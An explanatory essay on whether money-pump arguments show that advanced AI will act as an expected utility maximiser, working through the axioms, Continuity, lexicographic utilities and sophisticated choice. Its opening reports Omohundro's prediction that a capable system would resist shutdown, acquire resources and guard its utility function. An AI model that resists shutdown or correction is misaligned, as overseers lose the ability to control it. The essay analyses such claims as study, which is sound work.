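# Can the exploitation argument for expected utility maximisation be repaired?

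## The argument from exploitation and what it assumes

The exploitation argument is about how advanced artificial intelligence will behave. Its first premise is that someone can lead an agent through a series of trades to a sure loss unless the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility. Its second premise is that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses. The conclusion is that these systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. This matters because people have used the conclusion to predict what AI systems will do. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) reasoned that even a chess-playing robot, if capable enough, would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal.

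Critics dispute every step. Judging whether anyone can repair the argument takes some machinery, beginning with what expected utility is.

### Lotteries and expected utility

An agent, in this literature, is anything that makes choices: a person, a firm, a computer program. It chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single entry. A utility is a number that records how desirable an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

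EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that wins £12 if a fair coin lands heads and loses £8 if it lands tails. The bet gains ½ × 12 − ½ × 8 = £2 on average, but the £8 is the agent's fare home. Let the agent's utility be 0 for staying as it is, 3 for having £12 more and −5 for having £8 less. The expected utility of the bet is then ½ × 3 + ½ × (−5) = −1. Declining has a utility of 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility declines.

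The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the online encyclopaedia Arbital, that multiplying every utility by 9.2 or adding a million to each would not change any of the agent's choices.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Why should an agent weigh outcomes in this way at all? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in the 1940s that begins with preferences and derives the numbers afterwards. Write X ≽ Y when the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent when both hold. The expression pX + (1−p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Four axioms constrain the preferences:

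- Completeness: for all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can rank any two lotteries, where a tie counts as a ranking.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. An agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
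- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. The agent will give up the middling option for a good enough chance of the best one, and will hold on to it when the risk of the worst is high enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u.

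The proof shows what each axiom contributes. Suppose an agent prefers a restaurant meal to a sandwich and a sandwich to going hungry, and we assign the restaurant meal a utility of 1 and hunger a utility of 0. Given the other axioms, Continuity guarantees exactly one probability at which the agent is indifferent between a sandwich for certain and a gamble that gives the restaurant meal with that probability and hunger otherwise. If that probability is 0.6, the sandwich gets a utility of 0.6. If the agent is offered a coin flip between the sandwich and hunger, Independence lets us replace the sandwich with the gamble the agent likes equally well. The coin flip then becomes a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of the restaurant meal, with hunger otherwise. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of the restaurant meal. That chance is the lottery's expected utility,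 and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance. Completeness and Transitivity ensure that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its comparisons are consistent.

Under the theorem, an agent obeys all four axioms if and only if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. An agent that does neither is mathematically possible, and the theorem involves no trades, payments or losses. Anyone who wants to show that agents will obey the axioms therefore needs a separate reason for each one, since an agent that violates even one has no such utility function.

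### A money pump for circular preferences

The usual reason on offer is the money pump: a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free, though it knew the whole series in advance. The standard illustration uses circular preferences. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case by more than a few pennies. It holds A. A trader offers it C for A plus a penny, then B for C plus a penny, then A for B plus a penny. A decision tree lays out the possibilities, with a node for each point of choice and a branch for each thing the agent can do there:

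```
Node 1, holding A: offer of C for 1p
├─ refuse → A
└─ accept → Node 2, holding C, 1p down: offer of B for 1p
   ├─ refuse → C, 1p down
   └─ accept → Node 3, holding B, 2p down: offer of A for 1p
      ├─ refuse → B, 2p down
      └─ accept → A, 3p down
```

An agent that considers one offer at a time accepts all three and ends up where it started, but three pennies poorer. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The loss need not involve money. In an example from Arbital, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends with five apples and one orange. If she likes apples, she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges.

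The three-penny pump fails, however, against an agent that looks ahead by working backwards from the end of the tree. At node 3 the agent would take A, because it prefers A to B. Accepting B at node 2 would therefore leave it with A and three pennies down, while refusing would leave it with C and one penny down. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse. At node 1, then, the agent is choosing between A and C less a penny, and it takes C and makes no further trades. It has paid a penny for something it prefers to what it had, so it has not been exploited.

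A trader can get round this foresight by asking for the money first:

```
Node 1, holding A: offer to end the trading for 1p
├─ accept → A, 1p down
└─ refuse → Node 2, holding A: offer of B, free
   ├─ accept → B
   └─ refuse → Node 3, holding A: offer of C, free
      ├─ accept → C
      └─ refuse → A
```

At node 3 the agent would swap A for C. Refusing B at node 2 would therefore lead to C, so the agent would take B. Refusing at node 1 would then lead to B, and the agent prefers A less a penny to B. Because it looks ahead in this way, it pays the penny at node 1, although it could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

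The agent's preferences require each of these choices, which makes the series a forcing money pump. In a non-forcing one, the preferences only permit the losing steps, so the agent might choose otherwise. Even the forcing version assumes separability, which means that the choice at a node depends only on what can still happen and not on what the agent turned down earlier. An agent that could decide at the start to refuse three times, and then do so, would keep its penny.

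### From rationality to prediction

Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to machines in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. Earlier theorists had begun with a list of rules that a rational person ought to accept. A machine with a complicated history need not accept such a list, and Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, thought it a much stronger argument that breaking the rules would leave the machine worse off. He recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will spend its time and energy driving in circles.

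Omohundro also had a reason to expect machines to shed weaknesses that animals keep. When he was young, a male bird saw its reflection in the bumper of the family car, took it for a rival, and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution removes only the weaknesses that an animal's surroundings expose, and the bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving system would examine itself and repair its weaknesses before anyone exploited them. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro added the important condition that the system has an incentive to make a repair if it does not require too many resources.

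*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the talk, claims that self-improvement leads systems to converge on an architecture from von Neumann's economics. Its appendix tries to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith 2008) repeats the derivation with approval. The derivation starts with the money pump against cyclic preferences, then introduces a trader who profits from an agent that misprices lotteries. Say the agent values A at £10, B at nothing, and a coin flip between them at £7. The trader sells it the coin flip for £7, tosses the coin, and buys back whatever comes up at the agent's own price, £10 or nothing. On average the trader pays out £5 and makes £2.

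Smith admired the derivation because it needs hardly any axioms, but this second step shows only that the agent loses on average, not that a loss is certain. The trader loses £3 whenever the coin lands heads, and an overall profit becomes nearly certain only over many rounds. More seriously, the agent has a price for every object and every gamble from the outset. An agent with a price for everything can rank everything, so the derivation assumes Completeness when it should establish it.

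Yudkowsky took up the argument in two essays of the 2010s. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he priced Omohundro's circular journey at $50 a taxi ride, so that each lap wastes $150, and gave more reasons to expect such waste to disappear. Even if the system doesn't understand decision theory, its programmers may notice the taxi bills, training may reinforce cheaper behaviour, or the system may recognise the loss as a problem and change itself. His other essay describes a large family of mathematical results that all point towards expected utility, though he concedes that his own demonstrations are not proofs. Arbital refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the full case. That theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it begins with a numerical score for each outcome, so it cannot show that an agent must be able to rank every pair of outcomes.

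Philosophers had been using money pumps to argue that violating an axiom is irrational, because something is wrong with an agent's preferences if they make a sure loss the sensible next step. Omohundro and Yudkowsky use them to predict that advanced AI will not violate the axiom. Neither conclusion implies the other. An irrational pattern can persist if it does little harm, or less harm than removing it would. Training might also give AI systems preferences that satisfy an axiom that rationality does not require. And a forecaster has to ask whether real systems will know every trade in advance, which a philosopher can simply stipulate.

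### The three premises

Riley Harris, summarising a 2023 paper by the philosopher Adam Bales for the Global Priorities Institute, divides the argument into three claims, all of which Bales rejects. They correspond to these premises:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, there is a money pump against agents that violate it.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

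Exploitability and Avoidance together imply that advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms, and so, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, that it will maximise expected utility. This conclusion doesn't depend on Informativeness, but without that premise it would be of little use to anyone trying to prepare for such systems.

The words "as if" limit the conclusion to a system's outward choices. As Harris notes, a system can maximise expected utility in this sense without containing any explicit utility or probability function. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as he can. Suppose he takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, such as a $10,000 hygiene course for nurses that saves a hundred lives, and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000 per life, such as a $1 million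 liver transplant that saves one. If there are no options in between, an observer could equally well describe him as valuing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert may find pricing a life repugnant and may never have thought of a number.

Omohundro further claims that self-modifying systems need an explicit utility function and will guard it against change. Money pumps don't support this, because they concern only which choices an agent makes.

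All three premises have known weak points. Nobody has found a money pump for Continuity, only a series of trades that comes close to one. Philosophers dispute whether an agent is exploitable merely because it has preferential gaps, which are pairs of options between which it has no preference but is not indifferent either. The money pumps for Transitivity and Independence depend on separability. Against Avoidance, Harris reports that company boards often decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, even though this can produce exploitable preferences when no single director has them. He adds that avoiding exploitation in a sufficiently general way is computationally intractable, and that an agent with impeccable preferences can still lose money to someone who knows the stock market better. The problem for Informativeness is that any behaviour fits some utility function if the observer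 may choose the function freely.

### Three tests for a repair

Most of the proposed repairs keep part of the argument by giving up another part, and three questions help us judge whether they give up too much.

If a modeller assumes one of the axioms because it keeps the mathematics simple, the exploitation argument may no longer be an argument from loss. The assumption may be reasonable, but it gives an AI system no incentive to satisfy the axiom.

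The pumps above work on an AI system only if a trader knows the system's preferences and controls what it can choose, and the system knows the whole series of offers and reasons backwards through it. If systems in use seldom face anything like this, the pumps put little pressure on them to maximise expected utility.

The money pump for circular preferences, by itself, rules out only cycles of strict preference. An agent without such cycles may still violate Independence or leave some pairs of options unranked, and in either case its preferences can't be represented by the expected value of a single utility function.

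## Continuity: counting near-losses, dropping the axiom or assuming it

Continuity, the one axiom without a known money pump, seems easy to violate. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but who would not accept any risk of sudden death for the second candy bar. Continuity requires this person to prefer a gamble between two candy bars and sudden death to one candy bar for certain, if the chance of death is small enough.

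Bales thinks that the lack of a money pump defeats the exploitation argument as it stands, and he suggests three ways to repair it. We could treat something close to a sure loss as a sure loss, drop Continuity and work with the other axioms, or keep Continuity as a modelling assumption.

### Why Continuity has no money pump

Suppose an agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but violates Continuity. A trader plans a finite series of offers, which may include coin tosses, and shows the agent the whole series in advance. The agent works backwards. At each final choice it takes the option it likes best, which Completeness and Transitivity ensure exists. Where a coin toss leads to several of these choices, Independence ensures that a better choice after heads makes the whole gamble better, whatever happens after tails. The agent therefore starts with a plan that it likes at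 least as much as every alternative.

One of the agent's options is to refuse every offer. The agent would rank any plan certain to leave it a penny worse off below refusing, and so would not follow that plan. This reasoning does not use Continuity. It does require Independence to hold for ties as well as for strict preferences, and Gustafsson has a money pump for that version of Independence too.

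Gustafsson gives Stochastic Leximin as an example of preferences that are safe in this way. Between two lotteries, the rule favours the one with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on. (The printed definition reverses the comparison, evidently by mistake.) An agent that follows this rule violates Continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no trader can lead it to a sure loss.

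### Paying a penny to avoid a vanishing risk

Gustafsson and Bales both derive the nearest thing to a money pump. For preferences like those over candy bars, it takes four steps:

1. A ≻ B ≻ C.
2. B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The agent prefers one candy bar to any gamble between two candy bars and death.
3. A ≻ A− ≻ B, where A− is two candy bars less a penny.
4. A− ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from steps 2 and 3 by Transitivity.

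Step 3 assumes that an agent that prefers A to B does so by some margin, and would therefore pay some small price to have A instead of B. This assumption is about prices, not probabilities, so the argument isn't circular. It can fail for an agent that cares only about whole candy bars, because there may be nothing the agent ranks between one bar and two. Gustafsson proposes charging such an agent a chance of losing something instead of a fixed price.

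Now suppose that the agent holds a gamble that gives it two candy bars with probability p and death otherwise. A trader offers to remove the risk for a penny. By step 4, the agent accepts however small the risk is, whether one in ten or one in a trillion. This is quasi-exploitation. It is not a sure loss, because in one case in a trillion the penny saves the agent's life. Paying is also not a dominated strategy, because refusing leaves the agent with a risk that it cares about.

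Continuity can also fail in the opposite direction, when an agent prefers any gamble with some chance of A to B for certain. Let C+ be C with an extra penny, and suppose the agent likes C+ less than B. It would then swap C+ for a gamble that yields A with a one-in-a-trillion chance and C otherwise, and would almost certainly lose a penny for nothing. Gustafsson shows that, given the other axioms, an agent can violate Continuity only in one of these two directions.

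An expected utility maximiser stops paying at some point. Let r be the risk of C. Paying the penny is worthwhile only if u(A−) is greater than (1−r)u(A) + r·u(C), which we can rearrange as:

r > [u(A) − u(A−)] / [u(A) − u(C)]

If two candy bars have a utility of 0, losing a penny −0.01, one candy bar −1 and death −1,000,000, the agent will pay a penny to remove a risk of death only when that risk is above a threshold of 0.01 / 1,000,000, or one in a hundred million. Removing a risk of one in ten million is worth 0.1, so the agent pays, but removing a risk of one in a billion is worth only 0.001, so it keeps the penny. The same agent would accept any risk of death below one in a million for the second candy bar. Anyone who crosses a busy road to buy a candy bar accepts some risk of this kind. If death were a million times worse, the threshold would be a million times smaller, but it would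 remain above zero as long as the utility of death is finite.

### Counting near-losses as losses

Gustafsson closes the gap by adding a principle of rationality. Roughly, an agent that knows which trades are coming should not follow a plan that is arbitrarily likely to leave it worse off, by a fixed amount, than walking away would. He grants that this may be less plausible than the principle that an agent should avoid sure losses, but he still finds it compelling.

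One objection is that an agent might consider C infinitely worse than A, in which case paying a penny to avoid a tiny risk of C looks sensible. Gustafsson replies that such an agent should be willing to pay any finite amount to reduce the risk slightly, which seems fanatical. But he concedes in a footnote that an infinite difference may justify fanatical behaviour, and he limits his argument to agents with no rationally permitted infinite differences.

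The exploitation argument needs a reason to expect that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation, and Bales doubts that there is one. He imagines an AI system designed to promote wellbeing, which counts suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. Such a system might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then accept the same fixed loss to avoid any chance of that outcome, whether 10%, 0.1% or far less. This behaviour follows from a goal that its designers might have chosen on purpose, so it's hard to see why they or the system would treat it as a fault to fix.

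Such behaviour can become expensive. A system that pays a penny each to remove a million separate one-in-a-trillion risks spends £10,000 to remove a total risk of about one in a million. Although a developer might object to the spending, it is not a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense, because by the system's own standards the money has bought something more valuable than anything else it could have bought for the same sum.

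A more worrying possibility is that people would take advantage of the system. Someone could promise it infinite value in return for a single payment of £100, and it might seem bound to pay if there were any chance that the promise was genuine. Bales answers that, because the person may be lying, the system would have to consider whether there was a better way to pursue infinite value with the £100. If it gave the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept, but could spend the £100 on research with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the same infinite value, it would fund the research.

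This answer protects the system from swindlers only when it has a better use for the money, and it does not make the system less fanatical, since the system still spends the £100 on a remote chance of something infinitely good. Satisfying Continuity would not reliably protect it either. An expected utility maximiser that assigns a probability of one in a trillion to receiving a promised 10¹⁵ units of utility values the promise at 1,000 units, and will pay £100 for it if the money is worth less to it than that. The threat from swindlers therefore gives developers a reason to limit how much remote possibilities can influence a system's choices, but a system can satisfy Continuity without any such limit.

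### Dropping Continuity

In the early 1950s Melvin Hausner showed what the other three axioms imply without Continuity. An agent that satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence still maximises expected utility, but its utilities may be lists of numbers. The agent compares two lotteries by the expected value of the first number in each list. It compares the second numbers only if these expected values are exactly equal, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This theory is called lexicographic expected utility, and Peter Fishburn studied such models further in 1971. If the list has only one number, the agent satisfies Continuity and the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

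Hausner's theorem also raises a problem for Gustafsson's concession. It implies that if an agent violates Continuity but satisfies the other axioms, some differences in its preferences outweigh any lower-ranked difference, however large. These look like the infinite differences that Gustafsson sets aside. Unless he can show that rationality forbids them, his argument may not apply to any such agent.

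Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out a case with two ranks. They assume one unsafe outcome so bad that an agent prefers any safe lottery to any lottery with a chance of it, however small. Any safe outcome then has utility (0, v), where v is its ordinary value, and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The agent chooses the safest lottery and considers ordinary value only to break ties.

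Suppose a delivery robot has preferences of this kind. The unsafe outcome is a crash that kills someone, and ordinary value is the number of parcels delivered, with none delivered after a crash. It has three routes:

| Route | Risk of a fatal crash | Parcels if there is no crash | Expected utility (safety, parcels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.0010 | 10 | (−0.0010, 9.99) |
| Canal | 0.0010 | 12 | (−0.0010, 11.988) |
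| Motorway | 0.0011 | 1,000 | (−0.0011, 998.9) |

The robot prefers the canal to the park because they are equally safe and the canal lets it deliver two more parcels. It ranks the motorway last, giving up almost a thousand parcels to avoid an extra risk of one in ten thousand. It would do the same if the extra risk were one in a trillion.

The robot used parcels to choose between the canal and the park only because the table gives both routes exactly the same risk. If it estimated its risks from traffic data, two routes would hardly ever have exactly the same risk, so parcels would hardly ever matter. If staying in the depot were slightly safer than driving, the robot would never deliver anything. Ties are more likely when nothing the agent can do affects the higher rank, or when it rounds its estimates.

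Bales worries that a model with so few axioms might be too permissive to predict much. Judging by the robot example, dropping Continuity seems to reduce predictive power less than Bales fears. Unless its options tie on safety, the robot behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser that cares only about safety. Much of the usual theory of planning also holds without Continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove, without using the axiom, that an agent that faces a finite number of situations and discounts later rewards always has a policy that involves no randomising and is best wherever the agent starts. A policy here is a rule for what to do in each situation.

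A developer might cap the risk of a crash and tell the robot to deliver as many parcels as it can within that cap. This gives up more axioms than strict ranking does. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that maximising reward under such a cap can violate Independence as well as Continuity, and that the best policy may then have to randomise. Other models drop both Continuity and Completeness and use a set of utility functions.

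### One large weight in place of two ranks

A ranked agent violates Continuity over the set of all possible lotteries, but an ordinary utility function can order any finite set of lotteries exactly as the agent does. Let S(X) be the expected safety score of lottery X and V(X) its expected number of parcels. Let δ be the smallest difference in S between any two lotteries that differ in S, and let Δ be the largest difference in V between any two lotteries. For any weight W greater than Δ/δ, scoring each lottery by W·S(X) + V(X) gives the agent's ordering.

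If X is safer than Y, X gains at least Wδ from the weighted part of the score and loses at most Δ from the other part. Since Wδ is greater than Δ, X has the higher score. If X and Y are equally safe, the one with the higher V has the higher score. The scores therefore order the lotteries as the two ranks do. Each score is also the expected value of a single utility function that assigns 1 to every parcel and −W to a fatal crash.

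In the robot's case δ is 0.0001 and Δ is 998.9 − 9.99 = 988.91, so any weight above 9,889,100 is large enough. With a weight of 10 million, the canal scores −9,988.012, the park −9,990.01 and the motorway −10,001.1, which is the robot's own ordering. A weight of 1 million is too small, because the motorway then scores −101.1 and the canal −988.012, so the motorway ranks first.

The weight needed to match the robot's ranking depends on which routes are available. Suppose a tunnel opens that would let the robot deliver 1,000 parcels at a risk of 0.00100001. The ranked robot refuses it because it is slightly more dangerous than the canal, but with a weight of 10 million the tunnel scores about −9,000 and beats every other route. Restoring the ranking takes a weight of about 99 billion. Another route could have a risk even closer to the canal's and require a larger weight, so no finite weight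 works for every possible lottery.

Engineers use the same device. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an AI system that ranks deferring to humans first and its ordinary task last, with preserving its off switch, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects in between. He calls the combination lexicographic, but in the one-step version it is a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. This works because Nayebi bounds the task utility. Without a bound, a large enough gain on the task would outweigh any finite weight on deference.

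*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) describes the device as well known in linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. It works there even with infinitely many options, because only the finitely many corners of the feasible region need to be compared. But the weights in earlier results change with the constraints.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, met the same difficulty in simulations of automated driving. Their planner ranks safety rules above traffic law and traffic law above comfort. Applying the ranking exactly means solving several optimisation problems at every step, while a weighted sum needs only one. No single weight remained valid across the steps they sampled from a drive, and a typical weight was no longer valid by the next step. They also prove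 that if the penalty for breaking a rule grows with the square of the violation, in some cases no finite weight reproduces the ranking. Very small violations then incur almost no penalty, so the planner always gains by committing one.

Suppose an AI system runs on a finite machine that records risks in steps of one in a quadrillion, and the values in its lower rank lie between 0 and 1,000. Then δ is at least 10⁻¹⁵, Δ is at most 1,000, and any weight above 10¹⁸ reproduces every choice the machine can make between lotteries it can represent. The machine behaves as an expected utility maximiser, so the exploitation argument does not need a money pump for Continuity in this case, provided that the other three axioms hold. The machine would still pay to remove the smallest risk it can register. The practical question for a finite machine is how large the weights are, and Continuity places no limit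 on them.

A single reward can match an agent's choices, though, without matching its ranking of everything it might do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. They can find a reward that makes any single policy optimal, provided the policy doesn't randomise and depends only on the current situation. But when they compare all policies, including those that randomise, no single reward reproduces a ranking by two separate rewards, except in degenerate cases. Randomising lets an agent change its risk by as little as it likes, so there is no smallest difference δ from which to calculate a weight. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, and how the others are ranked affects which one training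 settles on.

### Assuming Continuity

Finally, Bales suggests using money pumps to justify the other axioms and assuming Continuity because it gives a simple model. He thinks this is worth taking seriously, as long as people who use the model remember that they have assumed Continuity.

If the money pumps for the other axioms succeed, the threat of loss gives an AI system a reason to maximise expected utility in one or more ranks. It does not imply that there is only one rank. The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needed Continuity to put every outcome on a single scale. So the threat of loss gives us no grounds to expect an AI system to accept a sufficiently small risk of its worst outcome in return for an ordinary gain.

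The assumption is safest when we predict choices among familiar options, since a large enough weight will fit them, but it can mislead us about new ones. An observer who had seen the delivery robot rank its first three routes might model it with a weight of 10 million and predict that it would use the tunnel, but the ranked robot would refuse. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly contrast two ways of planning a path past a hazard. A planner that adds a penalty for risk to the length of the path cuts through part of the dangerous area, while one that puts safety first goes all the way round.

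How a developer built a system gives some evidence about whether Continuity holds for it. Reinforcement learning usually works with a single reward, which is a reason to expect one rank, although the trained system's preferences may not match that reward. Other methods deliberately build in more than one rank. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward and use a second only to choose among the policies that do best on the first. It gives Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an example of a task that calls for this. Assuming Continuity for a system trained this way would mean assuming away a priority that its developer meant it to have.

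## Transitivity and Independence: whether past choices may count

An agent that violates Transitivity or Independence, unlike one that violates only Continuity, can be money-pumped into a sure loss, even if it foresees every offer. These pumps do not work on an agent whose choices may depend on what it has already turned down or risks it has already run. How strongly the pumps support the exploitation argument therefore depends on whether an advanced AI system would choose in that way.

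### Pumping an agent that looks ahead

The first money pump in print, from 1955, is about a job candidate and a corrupt dean. The candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. As Gustafsson tells the story, the candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because a better title is worth a slightly smaller salary, but he prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. The dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges him $20 for each swap.

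A candidate who knows the dean's plans can escape by working backwards from the last trade, as the agent in the three-penny pump did. He trades A for C and stops. Philosophers call this method sophisticated choice, or backward induction.

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way round this escape in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). His version has three rounds, and the dean repeats any refused offer in the next round. For simplicity, suppose that only the trade from B to A costs money, and that it costs $20. In round three the candidate accepts any trade, because each one gives him something he prefers. If he holds C in round two, taking B leads to A less $20 and refusing leads to B, so he takes B. If he still holds A in round two, taking C leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he takes C. In round one, then, accepting leads to A less $20 and refusing leads to B. He prefers A less $20, so he accepts,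 makes all three trades, and pays $20 for the contract he started with.

This reasoning depends on a prediction about what the candidate would do after refusing in round one. But the same reasoning implies that refusing would be a mistake. Having just made one mistake, he would have some reason to expect another, and if he doubts his later choices, he can't work out where refusing would lead.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes the difficulty by having the trader ask for the money first. Its Upfront Money Pump has the same tree as the second pump for circular preferences. The dean offers to leave the candidate with A for $20, then offers B and then C for nothing. The candidate prefers each offer to what refusing it would bring, so he pays at once.

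Backward induction recommends accepting each offer here, and once the candidate accepts one, he has no more choices to make. He therefore never has to rely on what he would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show this by contradiction. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The candidate then reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, so he still trusts himself to choose well. If refusing the second offer were rational too, he would expect to take C at the third. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and he would take B. Since he prefers A less $20 to B, refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

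The proof assumes only that the candidate stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as he has made no mistake. The same method fails in the case of the persistent dean, because the candidate faces more choices after accepting the dean's first offer. If accepting were itself a mistake, the candidate might choose badly afterwards and end up with C.

The loss can be large. Suppose the candidate would always pay one more cent to have A instead of B, B instead of C, or C instead of A, however much each already cost. The dean first offers to let him keep A for $1,000,000.02. If he keeps refusing, the dean will offer B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on down to C for one cent and finally A for nothing. The candidate prefers each offer to the one after it, so he accepts the first and pays over a million dollars for a contract he already held.

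Some philosophers object that the candidate does nothing wrong when he pays, because he can't make his later self refuse the other offers, so keeping A for free isn't an option. Gustafsson agrees that the payment makes sense given the candidate's preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents the candidate from keeping A for free.

Other philosophers have tried to do without backward induction. Tom Dougherty (2014) gives the agent one unit of each good, so that every trade improves its holdings whatever it does at the other offers. This works only if the goods come in units and the value of an extra unit doesn't depend on how many the agent has. John Cantwell (2002) lets the agent choose among A, B and C and then charges it for the one it picked. But an agent that started with A may finish with C less a penny, which it prefers to A, so it's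 hard to call this exploitation.

### From circles to Transitivity

Transitivity can fail without a circle of strict preferences. Suppose someone can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes to a cup of coffee, and so is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. Transitivity requires them to like one lump at least as much as three.

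Gustafsson's method for such cases uses small payments to turn the ties into strict preferences. The coffee drinker prefers one lump for nothing to two lumps for a penny, because the cups taste the same and the first is cheaper. For the same reason, the drinker prefers two lumps for a penny to three lumps for two pennies. But if the sweeter taste is worth more than two pennies, the drinker also prefers three lumps for two pennies to one lump for nothing. These strict preferences form a cycle, and the upfront pump works on it.

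The method assumes that a penny always breaks a tie, so that anything as good as two lumps is better than two lumps less a penny. This is a small part of Transitivity, and it is hard to deny for someone who is truly indifferent. But it may well be false for someone with a preferential gap, because a small payment need not settle a choice between things that the person can't rank.

### A pump for Allais preferences

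Many people violate Independence in a way the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. They prefer £1m for certain to a 10/11 chance of £5m, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of £5m to an 11% chance of £1m, because they will probably get nothing in either case and the larger prize is worth a slightly smaller chance.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let the utility of nothing be 0. The preference for the certain million requires u(£1m) > (10/11) × u(£5m). The other preference requires 0.10 × u(£5m) > 0.11 × u(£1m), and dividing by 0.11 gives (10/11) × u(£5m) > u(£1m), which contradicts the first requirement. The two pairs differ only in that each option in the second gives an 11% chance of the matching option in the first and an 89% chance of nothing, since 11% × 10/11 = 10%.

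To exploit the agent, a trader places the 89% chance of nothing before the choice between £1m and the gamble. The agent starts with a ticket that gives it a 10% chance of £5m, which it will learn about in two stages:

```
Node 1, holding a 10% chance of £5m: offer to rule out later swaps for £100
├─ accept → 10% chance of £5m, £100 down whatever happens
└─ refuse → first draw
   ├─ 89% → nothing
   └─ 11% → Node 2, holding a 10/11 chance of £5m: offer of £1m instead
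      ├─ accept → £1m
      └─ refuse → 10/11 chance of £5m
```

A sophisticated agent reasons backward from node 2, where it would take the £1m because it prefers £1m for certain to a 10/11 chance of £5m. At node 1, refusing the trader's first offer therefore gives it an 11% chance of £1m, while accepting gives it a 10% chance of £5m, less £100. If the 10% chance is worth over £100 more to the agent than the 11% chance, it pays the £100 to stop itself from taking the £1m later.

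If the agent had refused both offers, it would have the same gamble and be £100 richer, whatever the draws turn out to be. It strictly prefers each step it takes, so this is a forcing money pump.

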